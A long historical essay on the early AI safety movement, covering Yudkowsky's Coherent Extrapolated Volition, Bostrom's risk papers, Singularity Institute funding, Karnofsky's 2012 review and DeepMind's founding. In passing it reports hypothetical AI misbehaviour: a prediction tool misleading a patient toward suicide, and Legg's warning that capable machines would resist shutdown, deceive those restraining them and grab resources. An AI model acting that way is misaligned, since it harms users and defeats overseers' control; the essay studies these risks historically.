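In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) turned to what a Friendly AI should do. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

The proposal extends this to everyone. The first superintelligence would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act on the wishes that agree. Yudkowsky had refused in 1998 to give an AI fixed values. He still refused, arguing that its programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no more votes than anyone else. But in 1998 he had trusted the machine to find the right values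 on its own, and now he wanted it to derive them from people.

He named three things that could go wrong with such a prediction:

- Spread: a person's future wishes may be unpredictable.
- Muddle: the wishes may contradict each other, as when someone wants a banana only until they get it.
- Distance: the predicted wish may be so remote from the person's present thinking that they couldn't understand it.

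At first he wanted the machine to require much more agreement to steer people into a particular future than to rule one out. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the machine was to call a programmer or shut itself down.

Yudkowsky doesn't specify the central calculation. The AI takes a model of Fred's mind and, in his words, does "something complicated". His rules for combining people's wishes are nearly as vague. He says that a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. If the AI multiplied the strength of each preference by the number of people who held it, the minority would win once its preference was more than six times as strong. But Yudkowsky gives no unit for measuring strength and no reason to multiply, so two teams could follow his paper faithfully and build machines that do opposite things.

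Another problem is that the programmers have to supply a first definition of volition, which the machine then uses to choose a better one. Yudkowsky conceded that different first definitions might lead to different final ones, in which case the programmers would decide the outcome after all. Human values may also never converge, which the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists as one of the main difficulties.

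He was candid about much of this. Two days after writing the paper, he decided he had confused a method for asking people what they want with a description of a pleasant place to live. He left the correction in the text and warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

### Still planning to be first

The institute still intended to build the first superintelligence itself. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky imagines that "we" find the money and the people, solve the technical problems, and switch the machine on before anyone else carelessly builds one. He thought delay would help careless developers, because cheaper computing would let people with less understanding succeed by brute force. In 2001 he had marked regulation and giving up the technology with a minus sign, and selective support for projects with a plus.

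The Singularity Institute's resources fell far short of its ambitions. *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) announced in April 2001 that the institute was open to donations. That July the institute launched Flare, a programming language intended as a tool for building AI, and cancelled the project in 2003. In 2004 it used its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice*, to look for major donors to match a $10,000 fund for Yudkowsky's work. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and the investor Peter Thiel began matching donations at the end of that year.

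### Bostrom takes the subject to Oxford

Meanwhile, Bostrom was making the case to academics. His 2002 paper on existential risks, published in a transhumanist journal, sorted possible catastrophes into types. He ranked nanotechnology used as a weapon near the top, as Drexler would have, or Yudkowsky in early 2000. He also included a badly programmed superintelligence, giving the example of a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The example closely resembles the Riemann story from the year before. Bostrom's subjective judgement was that the total risk was at least 25%.

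The paper's transhumanism showed in its definition of existential disaster as well as in the choice of journal. Bostrom included cases where humanity survived but never developed into something posthuman. A reader who did not want to become posthuman could accept every fact in the paper and still reject that part of the definition.

In 2003 Nick Bostrom published an example that became famous, in which a well-meaning team makes a mistake in a superintelligence's goals. Its highest aim becomes manufacturing paperclips, and it converts first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Because paperclips are trivial and nobody in the story is hostile, the example shows more clearly than one about a weapon would that a mistaken goal can be disastrous by itself.

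Another paper from that year, "Astronomical Waste", supplied a reason to rank these risks above almost everything else. Bostrom assumed about 10¹³ stars in the local supercluster of galaxies and about 10¹⁰ people living around each. The arithmetic is:

10¹³ stars × 10¹⁰ people = 10²³ people alive at once.

A century is about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds. If each person lives for a century, then every second of delay in settling those stars costs

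10²³ ÷ (3.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10¹³ lives,

or some 30 trillion people who will never exist.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, although the same argument could seem to support the haste that Yudkowsky favoured in 1996. The stars will last for billions of years. Over one billion years, a delay of ten million loses 1% of the total, which is as much as civilisation gains if its chance of survival rises by one percentage point. A one-point reduction in existential risk is therefore worth a delay of at least ten million years. Bostrom had raised the idea of delay with Yudkowsky in 1998, when he asked him to consider waiting one year.

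The argument depends on counting it as a loss comparable to a death when a possible person is never born. Bostrom acknowledged that someone who cares only about people now alive would reach a different answer, because all of them would die before the benefits arrived if the delay were long. The argument also relies heavily on the size of the numbers. With 10²³ possible people in the sum, even a tiny change in the risk outweighs the good done by any ordinary charity, whether or not anyone can measure such a change.

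In 2005 Bostrom became the founding director of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, with money from the technology writer James Martin. One early recruit, Anders Sandberg, had been a regular on the Extropians' mailing list. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* describes the whole field between 2000 and 2012 as closely tied to transhumanism. Oxford gave AI safety the backing of a famous university, which the Singularity Institute, a small independent charity, lacked.

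The title of the historian Apolline Taillandier's 2021 study, "From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat", describes this change. "Boundless expansion" was the first of More's Extropian principles, and "existential threat" recalls Bostrom's paper. Another of her 2021 studies, on transhumanist stories about the future, takes its title from Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity".

Her title describes the overall shift well, but both ideas were present early and late. Some Extropians were already predicting in 1996 that machines would exterminate humanity, and Bostrom never gave up the goal of expansion. "Astronomical Waste" argues that the threat is enormous because people could otherwise settle so many stars. It therefore still measures the potential loss by expansion, the Extropians' first principle.

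### Webmind and the name AGI

In 2000 Yudkowsky gave a talk at Webmind, Goertzel's company in New York, which was trying to build a thinking machine. Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand who worked there and later co-founded DeepMind, came across Yudkowsky's ideas through the talk. Yudkowsky had hardly begun to work on Friendly AI by then, though, so Legg cannot have heard the finished theory. Legg has also credited Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he read at around the same time, with convincing him that powerful AI might arrive within decades.

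Webmind closed in 2001. About a year later, Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad human abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel feared would annoy others in the field, so he asked friends for alternatives. Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence".

Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security for a Foresight Institute conference. He meant systems that rival the human brain and can replace people in almost any industrial or military task, which is close to how companies use the term today. Goertzel learned of the paper only later, so the two seem to have coined the phrase independently, although both were part of the networks around Foresight.

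Legg's version was the one that spread. Yudkowsky wrote his 2002 paper on intelligence as a chapter for Goertzel's book, which came out in 2007. That year the Singularity Institute, where Goertzel was director of research, rewrote the purpose on its tax return to include "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel's annual AGI conferences began in 2008.

Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, shared the institute's concerns but not its strategy. In September 2008, in the comments on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he argued that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, and that anyone who tried to solve the safety problem without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He thought a small group that insisted on solving safety first was unlikely to build powerful AI before its rivals, and so was unlikely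 to affect humanity's future. Yudkowsky replied that safety was not a separate part that could be added to a machine later, and that he could see the problem only by putting his rivals and the time pressure out of his mind.

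## 2005–2012: donors, summits and the first outside review

When Legg and Yudkowsky argued about strategy in 2008, the Singularity Institute already had a Silicon Valley patron, Peter Thiel. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, met Yudkowsky at a Foresight Institute dinner in 2005 and set up a $100,000 matching fund at the end of that year. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, which copies its text from Wikipedia, dates the money to February 2006.

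The Singularity Institute followed with a drive to raise $400,000 in May 2007. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) described Thiel as the drive's backer, and Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) credited him with funding it, but according to Live Forever Club he gave only half of the matching money. Live Forever Club also puts his total gifts at more than $1,627,000. The institute's *Transparency and Financials*, on MIRI's website, lists his foundation among its major donors but gives no amount. Even the smaller amounts mattered, because the institute's total budget for 2009 was $541,080.

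It is less clear what Thiel thought he was funding. The 2007 appeal promised research on "safe, stable self-improving systems" and mentioned both "the opportunity and the risk", so it could have attracted donors who were excited about AI as well as those who were worried. Thiel said on stage in 2009 that once he had learned about the Singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world", according to The New Atlantis, whose reporter disliked much of the event. In late 2010 he asked other rich people to support eight organisations. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* mentions Foresight, the transhumanist association (by then called Humanity+), a foundation for reversing ageing and an institute for founding countries at sea. Someone with those interests could support the Singularity Institute without sharing Yudkowsky's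 fears.

In a 2022 talk, Thiel recalled a group that meant to build AGI and make sure it was friendly. Around 2015, he said, he noticed that it no longer seemed to be working hard on AGI and had become pessimistic. He complained that it had gone from transhumanist to Luddite. He had lost sympathy with the group by the time of the talk, which may have coloured his memory. But his account of the group's original aim fits Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, which assumed that the institute would build the AI itself.

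### The Singularity Summits

Thiel, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky started the Singularity Summit in 2006, and the institute ran it every year until 2012. Stanford University's Symbolic Systems programme hosted the first one.

| Year | City | Some of the speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | Stanford | Kurzweil, Drexler, More, Bostrom, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter |
| 2007 | San Francisco | Thiel, Goertzel, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Google's research director Peter Norvig |
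| 2008 | San Jose | Vinge, Kurzweil, Intel's technology chief Justin Rattner |
| 2009 | New York | Thiel, the philosopher David Chalmers, the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey |
| 2010 | San Francisco | Kurzweil, Legg, Demis Hassabis |
| 2011 | New York | Thiel, Kurzweil, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn |
| 2012 | San Francisco | Vinge, Norvig, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman |

Like the earlier Extropian conferences, the Singularity Summits attracted well-known scientists, but they also put researchers from Google and Intel on the same programme as investors who could fund projects. Hassabis and Legg used the 2010 Summit to meet Thiel, who then invested in DeepMind. Chalmers turned his 2009 talk into a long academic paper on the singularity.

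The New Atlantis describes a 2009 panel "on no particular topic" with de Grey, Yudkowsky and Thiel. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, moderated and asked what they would work on if the Singularity were not an issue. De Grey chose other existential risks, Yudkowsky chose human rationality, and Thiel chose competition, which he thought could go too far and crush people. The reporter found Yudkowsky condescending and Thiel charming.

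The institute used the Summits mainly for publicity. Tallinn valued them as a place to discuss and spread the institute's ideas. They were less useful for identifying who agreed with the institute, because a speaker or sponsor might simply like ambitious technology. The institute began seeking sponsors and tracking the Summits' costs only after it hired a manager, Amy Willey, in December 2009.

### Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Jaan Tallinn

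Most people who joined this network between 2006 and 2012 probably came to it through reading. Hanson and Yudkowsky were the main writers on Overcoming Bias, a blog that began in November 2006. Yudkowsky posted almost daily on probability, self-deception and the psychology of error, and occasionally on AI, which he presented as the problem that made clear thinking urgent. In 2009 he moved to a new forum, LessWrong, where readers could publish their own essays and vote on each other's. His collected posts, the Sequences, run to more than a million words. From 2010 he also wrote a popular fan novel in which Harry Potter is a rationalist.

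The institute gained staff as well as readers from these forums. Luke Muehlhauser, a blogger who had become a frequent contributor to LessWrong, joined the institute as an intern in April 2011 and was its executive director by November. The forums also reached the institute's most important critic, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. He wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that he knew about AI risk only from the two sites and from talking to Vassar.

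Tallinn's case is the best documented. He has told journalists that in 2007 he came across "Staring into the Singularity", the essay in which the young Yudkowsky had urged everyone to reach the singularity as fast as possible. Yudkowsky had long since abandoned that advice. The essay led Tallinn to Yudkowsky's newer work, and he asked to meet him. After a long conversation Tallinn began donating, and he became one of the largest donors to AI safety.

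In May 2011 Tallinn explained his thinking in a phone call and emails, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together. He put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits" and compared the situation to having a terminal illness, where doing nothing is much worse than trying a doubtful cure. The institute had been the first group to alert him to the problem, which he considered its greatest contribution by far. He admitted to knowing little about its research. He wanted it to develop practical tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it behaved unexpectedly.

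Tallinn had some reason to praise the institute, since a recommendation from GiveWell could have brought it money. But he volunteered several weaknesses, including that it seemed to have enough funding for its work at the time. The case comes close to the strongest grade of evidence because he read particular essays, met their author, changed his mind and donated. He might have found the idea elsewhere, such as in Bostrom's papers, though perhaps years later. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists his contributions as $1,631,447, including matching funds, almost the same as the total reported for Thiel.

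Dario Amodei, a young scientist who would co-found Anthropic ten years later, was also on the call. Tallinn said that working on AI safety felt like trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei answered that there might not be a bomb, or that it might look so different from what people imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off. He also thought that Google or Facebook might soon produce insights that changed how everyone understood intelligent systems.

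### The optimists and their companies

Kurzweil expected much the same machines as Yudkowsky but feared them far less. He joined the institute's board in 2007. The next year he and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize Foundation, set up Singularity University, which taught executives and entrepreneurs about fast-moving technologies. It was never an accredited university, and it rented space at a NASA research centre a few minutes from Google. Google's co-founder Larry Page supported the school from the start, and by 2010 the company had given it more than $250,000.

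Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering in December 2012. By his account, he had asked Page to invest in a company that would apply the ideas in his latest book about the brain, and Page persuaded him to do the work inside Google. His task was to help computers understand ordinary language. Kurzweil had built reading machines for the blind and early speech-recognition systems, so Google had a conventional reason to want him. Google already had a large neural-network project when he arrived. His job is firm evidence of a tie between Google and futurist networks, but there is little sign that it changed what Google built.

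New companies took up two more transhumanist goals in the following years. In 2013 Google founded Calico to study the biology of ageing, with Arthur Levinson, a former head of the drug company Genentech, in charge. In 2016 Elon Musk and a group of scientists founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants. Its first products were for paralysed people, but Musk has said that he eventually wants to let people merge with AI so that they aren't left behind.

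Both companies pursue transhumanist goals, but this is weak evidence by itself that transhumanist networks influenced them. Drug companies have an obvious interest in ageing, and Calico's leaders came from mainstream biology. Musk's motive is closer to transhumanism, but he took his term for the implant, "neural lace", from Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels.

### Karnofsky reviews the institute

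GiveWell looked for charities with measurable results, but its readers kept asking about the institute, which had none. In his 2010 post, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He did not think donating to the institute would do much good, but he was open to changing his mind and planned to attend that year's Summit.

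Some of the institute's supporters argued that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction would justify a donation. In the comments on GiveWell's post, the philosopher Nick Beckstead compared this to voting. One vote might have a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and voting can still be reasonable. If some effort has the same chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point, then with 7 billion people alive it saves, on average,

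1/10,000,000 × 1/100 × 7,000,000,000 = 7 lives.

Karnofsky was willing to act on small probabilities he could trust, and said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths. But he had no idea what probability to give the institute's success, and suspected that his mind couldn't assign a low enough number to any vague story. He called this "Pascal's Mugging", a term Yudkowsky had invented for a bad argument of this kind. Yudkowsky and Vassar didn't use the argument themselves and believed the institute's chances were much better than tiny.

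In May 2012 Karnofsky posted a full review, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on LessWrong. He advised against donating and made three main objections to the institute's case.

Karnofsky's first objection was that a "Friendly" superintelligence would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if the institute built one, even after a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof of its safety. Cryptographers often prove a system secure and later discover that the proof was wrong or that they had defined security badly. An AI's designers could make either mistake, choose values with terrible consequences nobody foresaw, or give the machine a faulty picture of the world. They would be making "the world's largest bet" on a theory they had never tested.

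He also accused the institute of ignoring a safer design, which he called tool AI. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would do best on some measure. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool displays it, explains the likely results and leaves the decision to the user. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. Karnofsky thought nearly all software worked this way. He expected that an extremely capable tool would let people study safety by experiment and might make the institute's theory unnecessary.

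Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the institute's scenario required too many things to happen in a particular way. AI might improve gradually, and specialised programs might transform the world before AGI arrived, making existing theories useless. Programmers might also build good behaviour into AI as a matter of course, since they usually judge a program's intelligence by whether it does what they want. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or nearly meaningless. In that case, he thought the institute's work would probably have no effect, but if it had any, he expected it to increase the danger.

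### Would a tool stay a tool?

Tallinn had found a weakness in this proposal in his 2011 emails with Karnofsky. Someone could connect the tool to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it about what to do and carries out the answers. In his example, the query was which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The two programs together would be an agent, even though the tool had no goal of harming anyone. Karnofsky agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, mostly because a person might use it to take over the world, and doubted that research on Friendliness would help in that case.

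Yudkowsky replied in June with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that the idea sounds simple only in English. Karnofsky had sketched a program that examines every possible action and reports the best, but no computer could do this for a hard problem. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube, which is always solvable in 20 turns or fewer. There are 18 possible turns at each step, so the number of 20-turn sequences is

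18²⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵.

A computer that tried a billion possibilities a second would need about 400 million years to check them all. A useful tool would therefore have to invent clever ways to search, perhaps by writing new programs, and its designers would have to make that process safe too.

Explaining the answer is also difficult. If the tool recommends a DNA sequence to cure cancer, people may be unable to check why it should work. A LessWrong commenter had also pointed out that a tool rewarded for accurate predictions could mislead people. If a patient asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, the tool might answer that death is certain and near. If the patient then committed suicide, the prediction would come true and the disease would be gone at no cost.

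Yudkowsky also rejected the charge of neglect. He said that Minsky, Good, Norvig and Hassabis had not thought of tools as the obvious solution either. A commenter countered that Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, two prominent AI researchers, did expect tools. Yudkowsky also argued that much software acts without human approval, including the programs that adjust a car's fuel mixture or trade shares. He concluded that whichever design people chose, they would need specialists who could look at the mathematics and see how it might go wrong.

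Karnofsky answered in the comments with a concrete proposal. He started from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. A tool version would calculate the best course of action and print it for people to inspect, and they would adjust the program until they liked what it printed. Yudkowsky replied that the proposal failed at its first step because AIXI can only pursue goals about the signals it receives. Nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world, he argued, even in a toy universe with unlimited computing power.

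The chatbots of the early 2020s were fairly close to Karnofsky's tools, since they answered questions and left people to act, but companies then connected them to programs that carry out their suggestions, much as Tallinn had feared. By 2016 Karnofsky had already moved towards the institute's view. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, might make agents easier to build than tools. He had also come to think that people would find it very hard to see how such systems reached their answers.

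### What the review changed

Karnofsky's complaints about the organisation were harder to dispute. Former employees had stolen $118,803, or 22% of the 2009 budget. The institute published little, had few impressive endorsements and set itself no real tests. He suggested that it develop a commercially useful product along the way, but Tallinn had thought this was like demanding that a cure for a fatal disease have some other use. Staff and supporters also seemed to believe they were unusually rational. Karnofsky had enjoyed the Sequences, but he thought they didn't demonstrate such rationality, just as good essays about basketball don't show that their author can play.

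He also doubted its two most famous supporters. Based on their Summit talks, he thought Thiel wanted faster innovation in general and Kurzweil expected safety to come from transparency and strong institutions.

Muehlhauser conceded most of this. In a comment on Karnofsky's review, he listed about twenty improvements since September 2011, including a donor database, a strategic plan, monthly progress reports and closer control of the bank accounts. Many came from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. When he first phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. As an intern, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate.

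All of these changes came before the review was published, so it could not have caused them. Karnofsky had put several of the same criticisms to the institute in a 2011 interview, which may have had some effect, but Muehlhauser did not say so. The institute did answer the review in writing. Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply, and the institute sent 13,940. In the discussion below Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a reader asked about an independent audit. Muehlhauser said he was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could carry one out. Yudkowsky added that the board had reported the theft even though it expected donors to punish it for doing so.

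Karnofsky was not on the institute's staff, but he was already close to its circle when he reviewed it. Vassar and Carl Shulman, another associate of the institute, had introduced him to AI risk in 2007 and referred him to Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste". Amodei, Beckstead and Cari Tuna read a draft of the review. Tuna's family fortune later made Open Philanthropy the institute's largest donor. In 2012 Karnofsky told donors who cared about existential risk to put their money aside until better organisations appeared. He said he found the cause itself promising and intended to investigate it further.

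### A new name and a narrower job

At the end of 2012 the institute sold the Summit and its web address to Singularity University. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. The old name had made it easy to confuse the institute's views with Kurzweil's optimism, and had put off some sympathisers. One of them recalls, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, being embarrassed to mention the institute because "Singularity" set off "insanity alarms".

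MIRI also gave up much of its former work. A new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, had taken over the training courses, and Bostrom's institute was studying strategy. MIRI concentrated on mathematics. At a workshop in November 2012, Paul Christiano, a young theoretical computer scientist, began work on a system of logic that could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. An AI that reasons about its own reasoning might need a similar system.

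Karnofsky later said that MIRI had improved after his review, especially in its focus. In October 2013, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met Karnofsky and Amodei for a talk that Open Philanthropy later published as *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. Muehlhauser gave other reasons for MIRI's shift to technical work. He thought that nobody else would do it, that it attracted cleverer people, and that universities took it more seriously. He also expected that some strategic questions could be answered only once people tried to design a safe system.

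The same conversation explains why MIRI kept its distance from companies building AGI. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of bringing results to a random AGI project at the last minute and making its machine safe. He believed its designers had to build in safety from the start. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, whose engineers accept a slower and more expensive design in exchange for guarantees. He expected the fastest route to AGI to be a "massive kluge" of machine learning and specialised programs, which would offer no such guarantees.

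Self-modification made Yudkowsky especially wary of testing as a substitute for proof. Suppose an AI rewrites itself 1,000 times, and each rewrite independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting its goals. The chance that its goals survive is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

Tests might not even reveal the risk of a single rewrite, because a superintelligence would face situations that no earlier version had met.

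Amodei asked where the need for such care began. If Google built an excellent vision system from neural networks that nobody fully understood, he asked, would MIRI put it in a Friendly AI? Yudkowsky said he would be broadly happy to, as long as it only interpreted images and didn't decide how the AI should change itself. He objected to building a whole machine from such parts and adding safety afterwards.

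He did not insist that MIRI build the first AGI. He said another project could do it if its staff were worried enough to design for safety from the beginning, but that this would take far more concern than he saw in any existing project.

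## 2010–2014: DeepMind's founders, investors and sale to Google

Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Yudkowsky helped the founders reach their first large investor, but he was presumably including DeepMind when he said in October 2013 that no existing AGI project was worried enough. DeepMind is the best-documented case of a futurist tie helping to produce an AI company, because journalists have interviewed most of the people involved.

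Of the three founders, only Legg came from the futurist networks. He had come across Yudkowsky's ideas at Webmind, and the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch later gave him a $10,000 prize for his research. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and computer game designer, and took a doctorate in neuroscience after his games studio closed. *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's (2026) biography of Hassabis, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him and on interviews with his critics, including Suleyman, with whom Hassabis has since fallen out.

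According to tianpan.co's summary of the biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Hassabis and Legg met at University College London in 2009. Suleyman, the best friend of Hassabis's younger brother, had no technical training. He had dropped out of Oxford, co-founded a telephone helpline for young Muslims and worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London.

### How the founders met Thiel

Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in 2010. Hassabis hoped to meet Thiel there, and he knew that Thiel loved chess. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he later told reporters. When they met, he talked about the bishop and the knight, which count as equal in value but have very different strengths, and didn't mention his company. Thiel invited him back the next day, and Hassabis pitched the company then. Thiel and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund,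 agreed to invest.

Accounts differ on where Hassabis and Thiel met and who introduced them. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), Yudkowsky introduced them at a cocktail party at Thiel's town house, where a chessboard stood in the living room. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby placed their chess conversation at the Summit and did not mention Yudkowsky. In Mallaby's book, according to an essay about it titled *Book Review*, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who then introduced Hassabis to Thiel. In *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Sam Altman, Keach Hagey writes that Yudkowsky introduced both Hassabis and Legg to Thiel, and she gives much more weight to Yudkowsky's relationship with Thiel.

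The writers may emphasize different details because they are telling different stories. Mallaby's main character is Hassabis, so the clever opening about chess matters most in his account. Hagey is interested in Thiel's circle. Metz's earlier book, *Genius Makers*, follows the scientists whose ideas set off an arms race between Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. The differences are minor, and most would be resolved if the meeting took place at a party for the Summit's speakers.

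Metz and colleagues put the investment at £1.4 million, or roughly $2.25 million. Mallaby told his audience that it was $2 million for half the company, which he called "a derisively small amount". His figures imply that DeepMind was valued at about $4 million, and Google paid about 160 times that less than four years later.

Mallaby thinks DeepMind had "no plan B" without this tie, because nobody else would have paid for AI research whose first product was more than a decade away. Hassabis had met similar reluctance in the 1990s, when he tried to raise money in London for his games studio and a venture capitalist offered him a job as a currency trader instead. But the claim that there was no alternative probably comes from Hassabis, and founders tend to remember their first investor as the only possible one.

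Yudkowsky's introduction was probably less important than the Summit. Hassabis had spent a year planning to meet Thiel and might well have managed it at the same event without help. But the Singularity Institute ran the event, and Thiel was involved because he was interested in the institute's subject. Without the institute and its Summit, the founders would probably have had to wait to start the company. Large companies were bidding for AI researchers by late 2012, so the delay might have been only two or three years, though the three founders might have spent that time working for someone else. The futurist connection changed when the company started and who owned it. The evidence that it gave Hassabis his goal is weaker, because he had wanted to build AI since his teens.

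### What the investors wanted

| Investor | When | Stake or sum | Most likely motive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thiel and Founders Fund | 2010 | £1.4 million | A very large return on an unfashionable bet |
| Tallinn's investment fund | Two later rounds (series B and C) | About 1% in the end | Concern about AGI |
| Elon Musk | After meeting Hassabis in about 2012 | A minority stake | A close view of a dangerous technology |
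| Google | January 2014 | About $650 million for the whole company | AI researchers and their technology |

Thiel had talked about saving the world at the 2009 Summit, but his firm treated DeepMind much like any other risky investment. Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026) credits Luke Nosek, a partner at the firm, with championing the deal when most people regarded AI as a dead end. Thiel gave his partners a lot of freedom and encouraged them to make improbable bets. When the partners later asked what the product was, Hassabis would reply that he was working on the biggest invention in human history, and they stopped investing. By the end of 2012 Thiel thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. An investor who mainly wanted to keep watch over AGI would have had more reason to stay in as AGI got closer.

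Tallinn took no part in DeepMind's first funding round, but his fund joined the next two. He has called it "moderately misleading" to name him alongside Thiel as one of the company's original backers, as people often do. In 2011 he had compared the danger from AGI to a terminal illness, so he was probably not investing just for profit. A 1% holding gives an investor some information and access but almost no power. At Google's price it would have been worth about $6.5 million, four times the total contributions MIRI lists for him, so buying shares in an AGI company could also pay for a lot of safety work.

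Musk became an investor in DeepMind through Thiel, whose fund had also invested in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk and Hassabis met at a conference the fund organised, and Hassabis then toured the rocket factory. Over lunch in the cafeteria, Musk explained that he planned to settle Mars so that people could survive a disaster on Earth. Hassabis said this would work unless superintelligent machines followed them there, a risk Musk hadn't considered.

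Musk invested in DeepMind soon afterwards, breaking his informal rule against putting money into companies he didn't run. Metz and colleagues say he wanted to be closer to the people creating the technology. Mallaby, less charitably, thinks Musk wants to be the dominant industrialist of the century. Musk's later attempt to buy all of DeepMind fits either motive. A stake was a poor way to control the danger anyway, because Google bought out the investors in 2014. Musk made a profit but was unhappy about the sale.

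### Legg on the danger

Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machines of unlimited intelligence. He defended it in Switzerland on 17 June 2008, before a committee that included his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, according to USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). As Manning's *Safe Superintelligence* explains, he defined intelligence by how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. He and Hutter had turned the definition into a formula:

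intelligence of an agent = sum over all environments of 2⁻ᴷ × V

An environment here is anything computable that an agent can act in and get rewards from, such as a game. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that could simulate the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

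Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable explanation of what it has seen so far, favours the simpler ones and picks the actions with the best expected reward. Nobody can build it because it would need unlimited computing power, but it sets an upper limit against which real machines can be compared. Legg's *Machine super intelligence* (2008) studied how closely computable agents can approach it.

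The formula doesn't account for what the rewards are for, so a machine could score very well while doing something terrible. The thesis ends with the implications of superintelligence. According to tianpan.co's summary, it warns that a capable machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off, because it couldn't achieve the goal once it was off, and that for the same reason it would deceive anyone trying to restrain it and gather more resources than its task required.

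In 2011 a LessWrong member who was surveying experts by email sent Legg a list of questions. The introduction to the published interview described him as a theorist and did not mention DeepMind, which was still keeping quiet about its work. He gave these answers:

- Human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050, barring war or disaster.
- AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind.
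- Once a machine reached human level, its makers would probably improve it further before it could improve itself. After that, progress might be very fast, or might run into limits that nobody could get round.
- Work on the risks needed much more money, but the main obstacle was cultural. Few people would take the subject seriously until AI had advanced.

The questioner also asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. Legg said it depended on the time allowed. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. tianpan.co presents these numbers as the range of his estimates at various times, but he gave both in this one answer about badly made AI, using a wide range to show that he didn't know.

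He was more definite about strategy. Asked whether people should learn to make AI provably friendly before building AGI, he called it a chicken-and-egg problem. He said researchers couldn't yet agree on what intelligence was or how an AGI would work, so abstract analysis of its safety would be "very shaky". He had said much the same to Yudkowsky in 2008. One reader of the interview objected that people could study a range of designs and check which were safe without building any of them.

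His position gave people who feared AGI a reason to work on it. It also suited the co-founder of an AGI company, although he had held it before the company existed. The thesis and the interview at least show that he did not start talking about risk later to please regulators or the public.

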